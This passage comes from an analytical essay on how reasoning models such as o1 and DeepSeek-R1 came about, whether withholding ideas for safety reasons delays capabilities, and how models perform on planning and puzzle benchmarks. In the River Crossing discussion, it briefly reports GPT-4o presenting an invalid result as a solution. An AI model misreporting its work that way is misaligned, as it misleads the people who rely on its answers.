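2. Score the reasoning at intermediate steps and train the model on those scores.
3. Use the scores to guide a search, then train the model to reproduce what the search found.
4. Splice together wrong attempts, corrections and a right answer, and train the model on the result.

Hoogland thought that the first was probably too inefficient, and that the last conflicted with reports that self-correction had emerged on its own. Rush thought something like the second was most likely. Lambert also leaned towards a complex explanation in his newsletter, Interconnects. *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* (2024) describes o1 as a system that recycles its computations in a very complex way, though it allows that everything might run through a single language model. After R1 appeared, Mowshowitz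 quoted Rush as concluding that the answer was the simplest of the four. That option describes R1 a little loosely, since GRPO also learns from failed attempts, and R1's recipe does not prove that OpenAI used the same one. But these guesses show that the public clues narrowed the options without identifying the right one, so DeepSeek still had to run experiments to find out.

Competitors may also have learned from the release to let a model write far more, as OpenAI's charts and sample chains of thought suggested. DeepSeek's first experiments with GRPO had kept answers short. A developer who already had the algorithm could allow longer answers at once. Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had wanted people to notice where the research was heading, and that he had been surprised by how many understood the significance of the inference compute chart.

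Byrnes's position differs from OpenAI's because a company that sells a model built on its secret shows everyone that the secret works. A researcher who keeps an idea in a notebook gives others no such evidence, but also has no proof that the idea is worth keeping secret.

### Did any developer use an idea that safety researchers had withheld?

DeepSeek almost certainly didn't need one. Its paper credits the people behind each contribution, several of whom had published the earlier steps. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding only outcomes could produce long chains of thought. Wang had previously led the research on *Math-Shepherd*, which made step-by-step grading cheaper, and now helped show that a model could learn to reason without it.

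The papers that Guo and colleagues cite for their main methods were public before o1 came out. They include work by researchers with safety motives, such as learning from human preferences and process supervision, but those researchers had chosen to publish it. Citations don't show ideas that were shared privately, and Mowshowitz quoted a reader's complaint that the paper contains almost nothing about the problems and environments used for training. Even so, DeepSeek described enough of its method for outsiders to see how the published parts fit together, and there is no obvious gap that only a secret idea could fill.

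The influence of an idea left unpublished for safety reasons is harder to rule out for OpenAI, which disclosed no recipe. In their accounts, the developers mention game-playing programs, failed experiments and a baseline that did better than expected, but no idea from a safety researcher outside the company. But OpenAI also employed people who worked on safety. Lightman had worked on process supervision with Jan Leike before he worked on o1, and Christiano, who recalls proposing in 2016 that models should learn to use chain of thought, had worked there too. An unpublished idea could have reached the o1 team in conversation, or when the company hired its author, without ever being cited.

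Information of this kind travels between organisations. Lambert and colleagues wrote that they had combined academic research with "partial details from proprietary methods", and Interconnects attributed the early leaks about OpenAI's project to its researchers' excitement. In both examples, however, knowledge left a company. A withheld safety idea could have mattered to o1 only if it had reached OpenAI from outside, and there is no known case of this. Anyone who had privately developed the same method would also have had less reason to stay quiet after o1's release, but nobody is known to have come forward with a dated note or draft.

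R1 also makes it less likely that o1 depended on an insight missing from the literature. Such an insight should have made o1 hard to match for competitors who knew only what OpenAI had disclosed, but DeepSeek came close within about four months, using an algorithm it had published before o1 existed. OpenAI may still have used an unpublished idea to make its training cheaper or more reliable, since DeepSeek's success shows only that such an idea was unnecessary.

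Some observers did not regard the method as a discovery. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* points out that, after o1 and o3, forecasts of AGI's arrival moved by only about a year on both the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. It suggests that forecasters might already have taken such progress into account, because chain of thought, even combined with reinforcement learning, was "not a new technology".

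## Why a published idea took years to work, and what disclosure could have changed

If chain of thought and reinforcement learning were both familiar, it is odd that combining them took so long to work. Zelikman and colleagues published STaR in March 2022, and OpenAI released o1-preview 30 months later, in September 2024. After OpenAI announced o3, a safety researcher asked in an online discussion why nobody had trained a reasoning model in 2022 or early 2023. These models seemed to be ordinary language models trained to get mathematics and programming problems right, without clever search or a new architecture. Developers already trained chatbots on human ratings, it was well known that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers, and people had often discussed combining the two. OpenAI may have been busy selling ChatGPT, but Google DeepMind had money and often tried unusual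 experiments, and there were many language model start-ups.

How much an earlier disclosure could have achieved depends on why the idea took years to work. A hint might have helped a great deal if developers were waiting for a reason to believe in the idea, but it would not have helped if they were waiting for better base models.

### Whether the base models were good enough

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 and 16 as typical numbers of attempts per problem. By the same formula as for GRPO's groups, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 1.6% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance of success, and 81.5% of the time if each has a 10% chance. A developer whose model had the 0.1% chance would waste nearly all of the computation on groups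 with no correct answer.

A modest improvement in the base model can be enough for the same training to fail on one generation of models and succeed on the next. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right with probability r. The probability p of getting the whole solution right is then r¹⁰, which is about 0.1% when r is 50% and about 11% when r is 80%. This ignores the possibility that the model notices a mistake and repairs it.

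The evidence fits this up to a point. STaR did not improve GPT-2, whereas R1-Zero started from a model that already got 15.6% of AIME answers right. Base model size still matters at a much larger scale. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models from the Chinese company Ant Group. The model with a trillion parameters reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 training steps, while the one with 104 billion reached only 71.7% after 5,200.

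Some companies already had adequate models long before September 2024. Google's Minerva solved a third of MATH problems on its first attempt in 2022, so groups of 16 answers would have included many correct ones. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had a solver based on GPT-4 that, given enough attempts, solved more than three quarters of their test problems at least once. Weak base models can therefore explain about 14 of the 30 months at OpenAI, leaving about 16 unexplained.

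One could reply that a model needs more than right answers to learn to reason at length. It must also sometimes check its work or change its approach, so that training can reinforce this behavior. A high score on MATH doesn't show that a model does this, and the base models of 2022 may have done it too rarely.

### Computing power, engineering and conviction

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation because the model has to write out every attempt. The *DeepSeekMath* experiment needed about 9 million answers, or up to 9.4 billion tokens, and a length limit ten times higher would allow ten times as many tokens. Even so, an early estimate put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $1 million, which Google or OpenAI could easily have afforded. That estimate covers only a successful run, and a team trying something new also has to pay for failed ones. It also has to compete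 for chips with colleagues who want them for larger base models or for paying customers.

Engineering problems explain the delay better than they first appear to. Developers usually run one program to generate answers and another to update the model. The programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, this small mismatch grew until training collapsed within about 800 steps. An existing remedy postponed the collapse to about step 2,700, and their own correction prevented it. Training also failed when they removed the penalty for drifting from a reference model. In another run, a loosely written format rule let the model add endless garbled text after its answer without losing reward.

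A team whose reward crashed at step 800 could reasonably have decided that the idea was bad. Someone replying to the safety researcher's question said this problem is general in machine learning. People can spend months on a new method without knowing whether the method is wrong or their code has a subtle error, so anyone with a product to ship prefers what already works. The safety researcher had guessed that the obvious approach must need some strange extra trick. R1's published recipe has none, but making a simple recipe stable takes careful work. Training may have been easier to keep stable with smaller models and shorter answers than in the trillion-parameter runs.

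Researchers also had reasons to doubt that the idea would work. Many expected a model rewarded only for its final answers to write nonsense that happened to reach the right answer, which was one argument for grading each step. One engineer later compared this kind of training to teaching a model to predict where the planets will be years from now and hoping to find the laws of motion in its rough notes. Published results, such as GRPO's modest gain on MATH, were not encouraging either.

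The response to o1 suggests that confidence mattered a great deal by 2024. Competitors showed their own reasoning models within a few months, too soon for base models, chips or engineering skill to have improved much. But everybody now knew that the approach worked, although some competitors may have started work before o1 appeared. The most plausible account is that weak models held back most attempts in 2022, and that from 2023 the main obstacles at the largest laboratories were difficult engineering problems and too little confidence to keep working on them.

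### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

If training can reward only what a model already does occasionally, it may not teach the model anything new. Researchers have argued about this since early 2025, mostly using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 indicates what a model can do if someone checks 256 attempts at each problem.

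Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For programming and images, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions. The RLVR-trained models were well ahead at pass@1, but as k grew, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its RLVR-trained version at k = 128.

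A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 1%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, so pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%, while the trained model's can't exceed 50%.

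To check whether the base models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 such problems. At least one chain of thought was sound for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME 2024, the base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. Distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k at every k they tested. They concluded that RLVR makes a model find its good solutions more reliably, while distillation can give it new ones.

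A 2025 reply states the opposing view in its title, *ProRL: Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models*. The literature is still divided. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) cites both *ProRL* and *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, where SFT means training on worked examples.

Chen and colleagues offered the most useful explanation of the disagreement. Training with eight attempts per problem mostly adjusts the model on problems it solves at least once in those eight attempts. A model that succeeds one time in eight is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so more practice on these problems cannot raise pass@256. But it can lower pass@256 by making the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256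 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The total can therefore fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model learned to solve some of them but stopped solving a larger number of others that it had solved before. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, making its wrong answers less likely, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks. Their experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and one set of training problems. Also, 256 failures do not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

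Tang and colleagues saw pass@1024 rise early in the training of a trillion-parameter model and then level off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe an initial phase of discovery followed by a long phase of sharpening. They still think that what a model learned from text sets a firm upper limit, and that reinforcement learning cannot supply a mathematical concept the model did not learn from text.

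Studies of what happens inside the models also disagree. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic mistakes in a model's reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, which suggests the model's representation of mistakes did not improve. But this was a 1-billion-parameter model on primary-school arithmetic, and its accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, though that is a difference of three problems out of 128. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, reports 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were close to zero early in training and clearly present by the end.

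Part of the dispute is about the word "new". A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so in principle a base model could write any proof. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal result that this kind of training makes no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But a model may have simpler skills that it can practise separately. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), RLVR improves these until the model can combine them in solutions that were previously absent. This effect could be large, since by the earlier arithmetic, raising each of ten steps from 50% to 80% reliability makes the whole solution about a hundred times more likely. With 30 steps, the increase is more than a millionfold, and no practical number of samples would have revealed the ability before training.

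For the small models and short training runs that most academics study, the evidence favours the view that RLVR mainly draws out existing ability. The evidence for this view is much weaker for long runs on the largest models, which few outsiders can test.

### What either answer implies for a secret ingredient

If RLVR draws out existing ability, developers had been building the main ingredient of reasoning models for years by training on ever more text. A critic who said in 2022 that language models could not deliberate would have been overlooking an ability they had but rarely used. A silent researcher could have withheld, at most, a more efficient way to reach that ability. Anybody with a strong base model and a list of answers could have found it by sampling many solutions and reading the best ones.

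If RLVR creates new ability, the training itself is the missing ingredient, and evidence that it works would have helped a competitor much more. But the basic idea had been in print since 2022, so the only possible secret was how to carry it out.

More RLVR may not supply the ingredients that sceptics still think are missing. If RLVR is confined to what a base model can already do, it will not add an ability that base models lack altogether, and developers would need another method. The more limited RLVR is, the more valuable an unpublished method could be.

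### Ideas, proof and recipes

A researcher can publish an idea, proof that it works, or a recipe that others can follow. For reasoning models, these were published at different times. STaR made the idea public, and o1 arrived 30 months later. OpenAI's charts then provided proof without a recipe, and DeepSeek showed a comparable system about ten weeks later. After DeepSeek published its recipe, Yue and colleagues soon tested models from several independent open projects. Comparing the 30 months with the ten weeks exaggerates the value of proof, because anyone who took up the idea in 2022 had a worse base model than a company responding to o1.

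Proof that something is possible does not always help others as much as o1 did. In the 1670s, Antonie van Leeuwenhoek told the Royal Society that he had seen microorganisms, but he kept his best lens-making methods secret. His readers knew such lenses were possible but lacked the skill to make them, and other makers reportedly took decades to match his microscopes. Developers who saw o1, by contrast, already had most of the skills they needed.

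A safety researcher outside the large companies was unlikely to have a recipe for reasoning models or proof that they worked, because getting either required a strong base model and enough chips to generate millions of answers. Someone inside a company might have had both, but colleagues would have known too, so the company's secrecy would have mattered more than one employee's silence. Either researcher could also have kept quiet about the idea itself, but it was public after March 2022.

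Published results like o1's could have appeared as early as May 2023, when OpenAI already had a capable solver. If competitors had then needed about four months, as DeepSeek did to release R1, they would have had reasoning models by the autumn of 2023, about a year before o1-preview. That year is a rough upper limit on how much sooner proof could have brought their models, since few of them had a base model as good as GPT-4 at the time. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have had such results then.

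The situation would be very different for the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects. If one gaming GPU is enough to train it, a lone researcher could work out the idea, show that it works and write the recipe without any company knowing. Publishing would also reach a much wider audience. Some people worry most about disclosing methods that a university group could apply to a freely available model for a few thousand dollars, because a few cautious laboratories could no longer control who used them.

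### Estimating the months gained by disclosure

A simple product gives the time by which publication would be expected to bring a result forward:

months gained = P(idea is right) × P(laboratories lack it) × P(they notice and adopt it) × months until independent discovery

The first factor is p in the inequality for silence, and Δ is the product of the other three. The table applies the formula to an idea that is already public and to a method that nobody else has. All the figures are invented.

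| Factor | Public idea | Unknown method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the idea is right | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Probability that laboratories lack it | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Probability that they notice and adopt it | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Months until independent discovery | 24 | 120 |
| Expected months gained | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Ten years for the unknown method is consistent with *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, where Byrnes called 10 or 20 years more than enough time for people to invent and scale up techniques that did not yet exist.

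The estimated gains from publishing the public idea and the unknown method are about 10 and 16 days, and they are small for different reasons. Laboratories almost certainly have the public idea already. The unknown method is probably wrong, and laboratories would probably ignore it even if it were right. The estimate for the public idea would rise to 6.5 months if laboratories turned out to lack it, and the estimate for the unknown method would rise to almost 11 months if it turned out to be right.

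A convincing demonstration changes the second case most. Suppose it raises the chance that the method is right to 0.9 and the chance that laboratories adopt it to 0.8. The expected gain from publishing would then be 78 months, more than a hundred times the original figure. A researcher with a working prototype therefore faces a very different decision from one who has the same idea but only a hunch that it works.

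The outcomes are also uneven, which the averages don't show. With the unknown method, there is about a 1 in 220 chance that publication brings the result forward by ten years, and otherwise it changes nothing. With the public idea, there is about a 1 in 74 chance of gaining two years. Reasoning models are evidence about the first column only, because they show that laboratories had the idea and that several could make it work within months once they were confident.

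The formula has two weaknesses. First, it treats the factors as independent, but a simple idea that thousands of researchers have missed is less likely to be right than one they have missed because it is strange or difficult. Second, it should measure the months between working systems, because a better idea saves no time while something else is delaying the field. If a researcher had thought of STaR in 2020 and published it at once, the idea would have been two years early, but the base models would still have been too weak.

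### How soon would somebody else have found it?

The longest factor in the estimate is also the hardest to judge. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. *148 Simultaneous Inventions*, in the You On AI Field Guide, includes calculus, natural selection and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

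The history of reasoning models supports the view that a researcher with a good idea should assume someone else is close behind. Two groups invented Expert Iteration within months of each other, and DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar recipes in the same week.

But a list of simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. Single discoveries are also hard to recognise, because once a result is in print, other people stop looking for it and nobody learns how long they would have taken. The clearest evidence comes from published work that other scientists overlooked. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and others found them independently only around 1900.

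Mendel's case supports both sides. It suggests that an important discovery can be more than 30 years ahead of its field, so the number of months in the formula may be large. It also shows that publication can have almost no effect, so the chance that others notice and adopt the idea may be tiny.

Byrnes also gives the example of belief propagation, asking why nobody had published it 20 years before Judea Pearl did in 1982. Robert Gallager had published a version in 1962, as a way to correct errors in transmitted messages. Engineers largely neglected his codes until the 1990s, and researchers recognised only later that his method was closely related to Pearl's. Byrnes is right that a valuable idea can remain unused for decades, but this one was neglected even though it was public, so silence would have delayed very little.

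### What a short delay is worth

Delay may be worth something even if others would soon find the idea. One participant in the debate made the comparison that he would rather die of cancer in 12 months than in 6. Byrnes similarly would rather powerful AI came later, even if only a little, because he thinks people are making slow but steady progress on preparing for it.

This argument requires the delay to be longer than the preparation that silence prevents, with both measured in months of safety work. Suppose the unknown method is right. With the invented figures above, silence then gives an expected delay of 0.9 × 0.1 × 120 = 10.8 months. Publication might help safety researchers work faster for the next five years, because they would know what kind of system to prepare for. To make up for 10.8 lost months out of 60, it would have to speed them up by 18%. That would be a large effect for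 one idea, but it is possible if they would otherwise be preparing for the wrong kind of system.

For the public idea, the same calculation gives 0.05 × 0.3 × 24 = 0.36 months, so a speed-up of 0.6% is enough. The benefit would also be smaller, since safety researchers could already have read the idea elsewhere, but hearing from a respected colleague that it was the most promising one might easily speed them up by 0.6%. Silence is therefore about 30 times easier to justify for the unknown method, although the two cases looked nearly equal in the table.

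Anyone who was confident in 2022 that developers would soon apply reinforcement learning to chains of thought could have explained why and encouraged others to study whether such training leaves a model's written reasoning a reliable guide to how it reaches its answers. A few people did discuss this question, but outsiders had no openly available reasoning model to examine until Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024. Researchers could still have run small experiments on weaker models two years earlier. Privately warning a few safety researchers would have made some of this work possible with less risk of helping developers, provided those researchers kept the warning to themselves.

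## 2024 to 2026: How far the gaps in planning and search closed

Reasoning models have closed most of the gap in planning and much of the gap in deliberation, but only part of the gap in search. Published scores can obscure this because they do not always separate the model's own work from that of outside software. If a model writes a search program and runs it, the program does the searching. Kambhampati had always said that language models could be useful alongside outside software, so only results from a model working alone can prove him wrong about the model itself.

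### Planning

Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview on PlanBench within a week of the model's release. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the results, using LRM to mean large reasoning model. On the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, o1-preview solved 97.8%, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It solved 52.8% on Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading names and on which no earlier model had reached 5%. With random strings as names, it solved 37.3%. The group had long described language models as approximate retrievers, but now called o1 an approximate reasoner.

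o1-preview did worse on longer problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

The researchers also made 100 of the small problems unsolvable by adding a goal that conflicted with the others. The model correctly called 27 of them unsolvable. For 54 it wrote a full plan, which could not be correct, and for the other 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation. Five blocks can stand on a table in only 501 different arrangements, so a program could check them all and identify an unsolvable problem almost immediately.

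o1-preview was also expensive. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller study of o1, reports that its results improved further when an outside checker rejected its bad plans, as in the LLM-Modulo framework.

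Later models did far better on much harder problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared them with classical planners on 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, and later added models from 2026. PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, but theirs had up to 477, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. The models worked without tools and received each problem in a formal planning language, with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The planners had 30 minutes per problem. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a planner, and repeated the test.

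| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, and this lead comes entirely from two domains with repetitive plans. In one, the solver makes sandwiches and serves them to children with allergies. In the other, a worker collects spanners along a one-way path and uses them to tighten nuts. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 problems in these two domains, and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains combined, Gemini solved 25 fewer problems than Scorpion Maidu.

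The results with random names are better evidence of planning than the lead itself. Howard said in 2023 that models failed at problems of this sort unless their training included something similar. Gemini's chains of thought show that it often recognised the familiar puzzle behind the random strings in four of the domains. It never did so in the other four, yet it solved 134 problems there with random names, compared with 141 with ordinary ones. Recognition therefore cannot explain most of its success.

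Large problems are still difficult for some newer models. *PDDLCoder* (August 2026) reports that a model prompted to reason step by step still struggles to write workable plans for complex problems, and that its results depend on the number of objects involved. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, though, step-by-step prompting did better than most methods in which a model writes a formal description of the problem and a planner solves it.

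Added software can also make up for a lack of reasoning training. *GenePlan* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini write planning programs and improve them over many rounds. The programs scored 0.91, close to the 0.93 scored by the planner Fast Downward, on a scale where 1 means the best plan for every problem and 0 means no solutions. The models did much worse at writing the programs when the researchers removed the meaningful names.

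Language models can now plan if any valid plan will do. Classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest possible plan, and they use far less energy. Corrêa and colleagues ran the planners on a single processor core, while R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. A secret planning method could therefore still save a developer a lot of money, even though models can plan without it.

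### Search and the Apple puzzles

In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often avoided the need to search by putting every block on the table first. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to test reasoning more directly with four puzzles whose size they could adjust.

1. **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
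2. **Checker Jumping.** Swap n red checkers with n blue ones on a line with one empty space. Checkers slide or jump forward and can never go back. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
3. **River Crossing.** Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
4. **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks, as in PlanBench.

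"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 alongside V3, the ordinary model that shares its base, and some other reasoning models on puzzles. A simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, which differed between puzzles and models, both kinds scored close to zero. R1 solved 18% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and practically none with nine.

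Even when the prompt included an algorithm for Hanoi or Checker Jumping and the model had only to follow it, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, considered the results devastating and concluded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that the chances of such models reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He acknowledged that many people also fail at Hanoi with eight disks, but argued that people invented computers to do such tasks more reliably.

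### Which objections to the Apple paper hold up

Critics replied within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models had reached their output limits or had stopped early rather than write out thousands of moves. Lawsen credited Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows about 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191 moves).

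Output limits cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, which Lawsen acknowledged came well before the limit. The evidence also counts against the possibility that the models chose to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255, long before length could be a problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a repetition of the Hanoi test in which models never cut their answers short. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks.

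Accumulated error, the effect that LeCun's formula describes, is a better explanation. A model that gets 99% of moves right would complete 73% of five-disk puzzles without a mistake, but only 8% of eight-disk ones. So a steady error rate can produce a sudden collapse, as Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) pointed out in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models wrote only the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labelled in a random order to rule out memorised answers. Accuracy again collapsed as the required number of moves grew, and the curve matched a model of small random errors.

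However, a constant error rate does not explain everything. It would put the first mistake at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search. In the best solution, every second move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve that disk. A solver who knows this never has to compare alternatives. Failure at the puzzle therefore shows that a model cannot reliably carry out a long routine, which is a serious weakness but not a weakness in search.

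River Crossing provides more evidence about search, once the impossible cases are removed. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. They dropped those cases when they revised the paper, and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

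Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only. It reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but did badly with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is long but easy, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same pattern works until everyone is over. In the smaller puzzles, few crossings are safe at any point, and a solver has to search for the ones that lead to a solution. The model had more trouble with the puzzles that required more search, even though their solutions were shorter.

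### The same puzzles with tools and newer models

Tools change these results greatly. Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, and reported very high accuracy in a small preliminary trial. Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the River Crossing puzzle with five pairs and a boat that holds three. Without tools, it failed and sometimes concluded that solvable versions were logically impossible. With Python, it wrote a breadth-first search program, which checks every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal.

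GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, also solved the small puzzles with Python, so access to Python mattered more there than reasoning training. The two models differed on the puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, which has too many positions for a simple search. GPT-4o ran a faulty strategy and presented the invalid result as a solution. o4-mini's first strategy was also faulty, but it simulated the crossings, found the mistake and switched to a method that worked. This is only one example from each model, but critics had said language models could not test an approach, reject it and try another, as o4-mini did here.

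Shojaee and colleagues objected that testing a model with tools shows little about its own reasoning, because its training data probably includes correct programs for these puzzles. They are right if the question is only whether the model can search, but people worried about what AI systems can do in the world have less reason to exclude tools.

Other researchers kept the model away from code but surrounded it with software. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a task of more than a million steps, the length of Hanoi with 20 disks. It uses a separate model call for each step and takes votes until one answer is k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability r, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

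1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r)ᵏ)

With r at 99% and k at 4, the right answer loses about once in 96 million steps, so all of a million steps would be correct about 99% of the time. But if r is only 40% at some step, the right answer wins 16% of the time, and requiring a bigger lead lowers that chance further.

Checker Jumping has steps like that. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several newer models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors at most positions, but at a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, and voting could not correct the errors. Software that had the models look eight moves ahead and compared overlapping predictions worked much better. With it, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour, which takes 288 moves, and 80% of those with 17. The models in the Apple tests, which had no such software,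 had collapsed at about four of each colour, or 24 moves.

Models working alone can also carry out longer routines than before. In a deliberately simple task from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in one answer, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The main evidence that newer models still collapse on such puzzles is weaker. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other models on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain size, and that longer reasoning did not reliably help. However, their worked example of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs stops one pour before the solution and presents the result as correct. The finding is plausible for very large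 puzzles, since any error rate above zero eventually causes a collapse as puzzles grow, but it is little help in judging how much larger puzzles must now be before models collapse.

### Backtracking inside the chain of thought

The Apple team also used its simulator to check the partial solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought. On moderately hard puzzles, wrong solutions tended to come first and right ones later, as one would expect if the model was trying solutions and correcting itself. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on an early wrong answer and spent the rest of its tokens on it.

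In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied where such self-correction comes from. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Both received the same reinforcement learning, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked some of the time, while Llama rarely did.

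The researchers then trained Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. It did about as well when the examples ended in wrong answers, so backtracking mattered more than the correctness of the solutions. This supports the earlier suspicion that the base models of 2022 may have backtracked too rarely for training to reinforce it. Countdown is a simple game, though, and results from models of 3 billion parameters are weak evidence about the largest ones.

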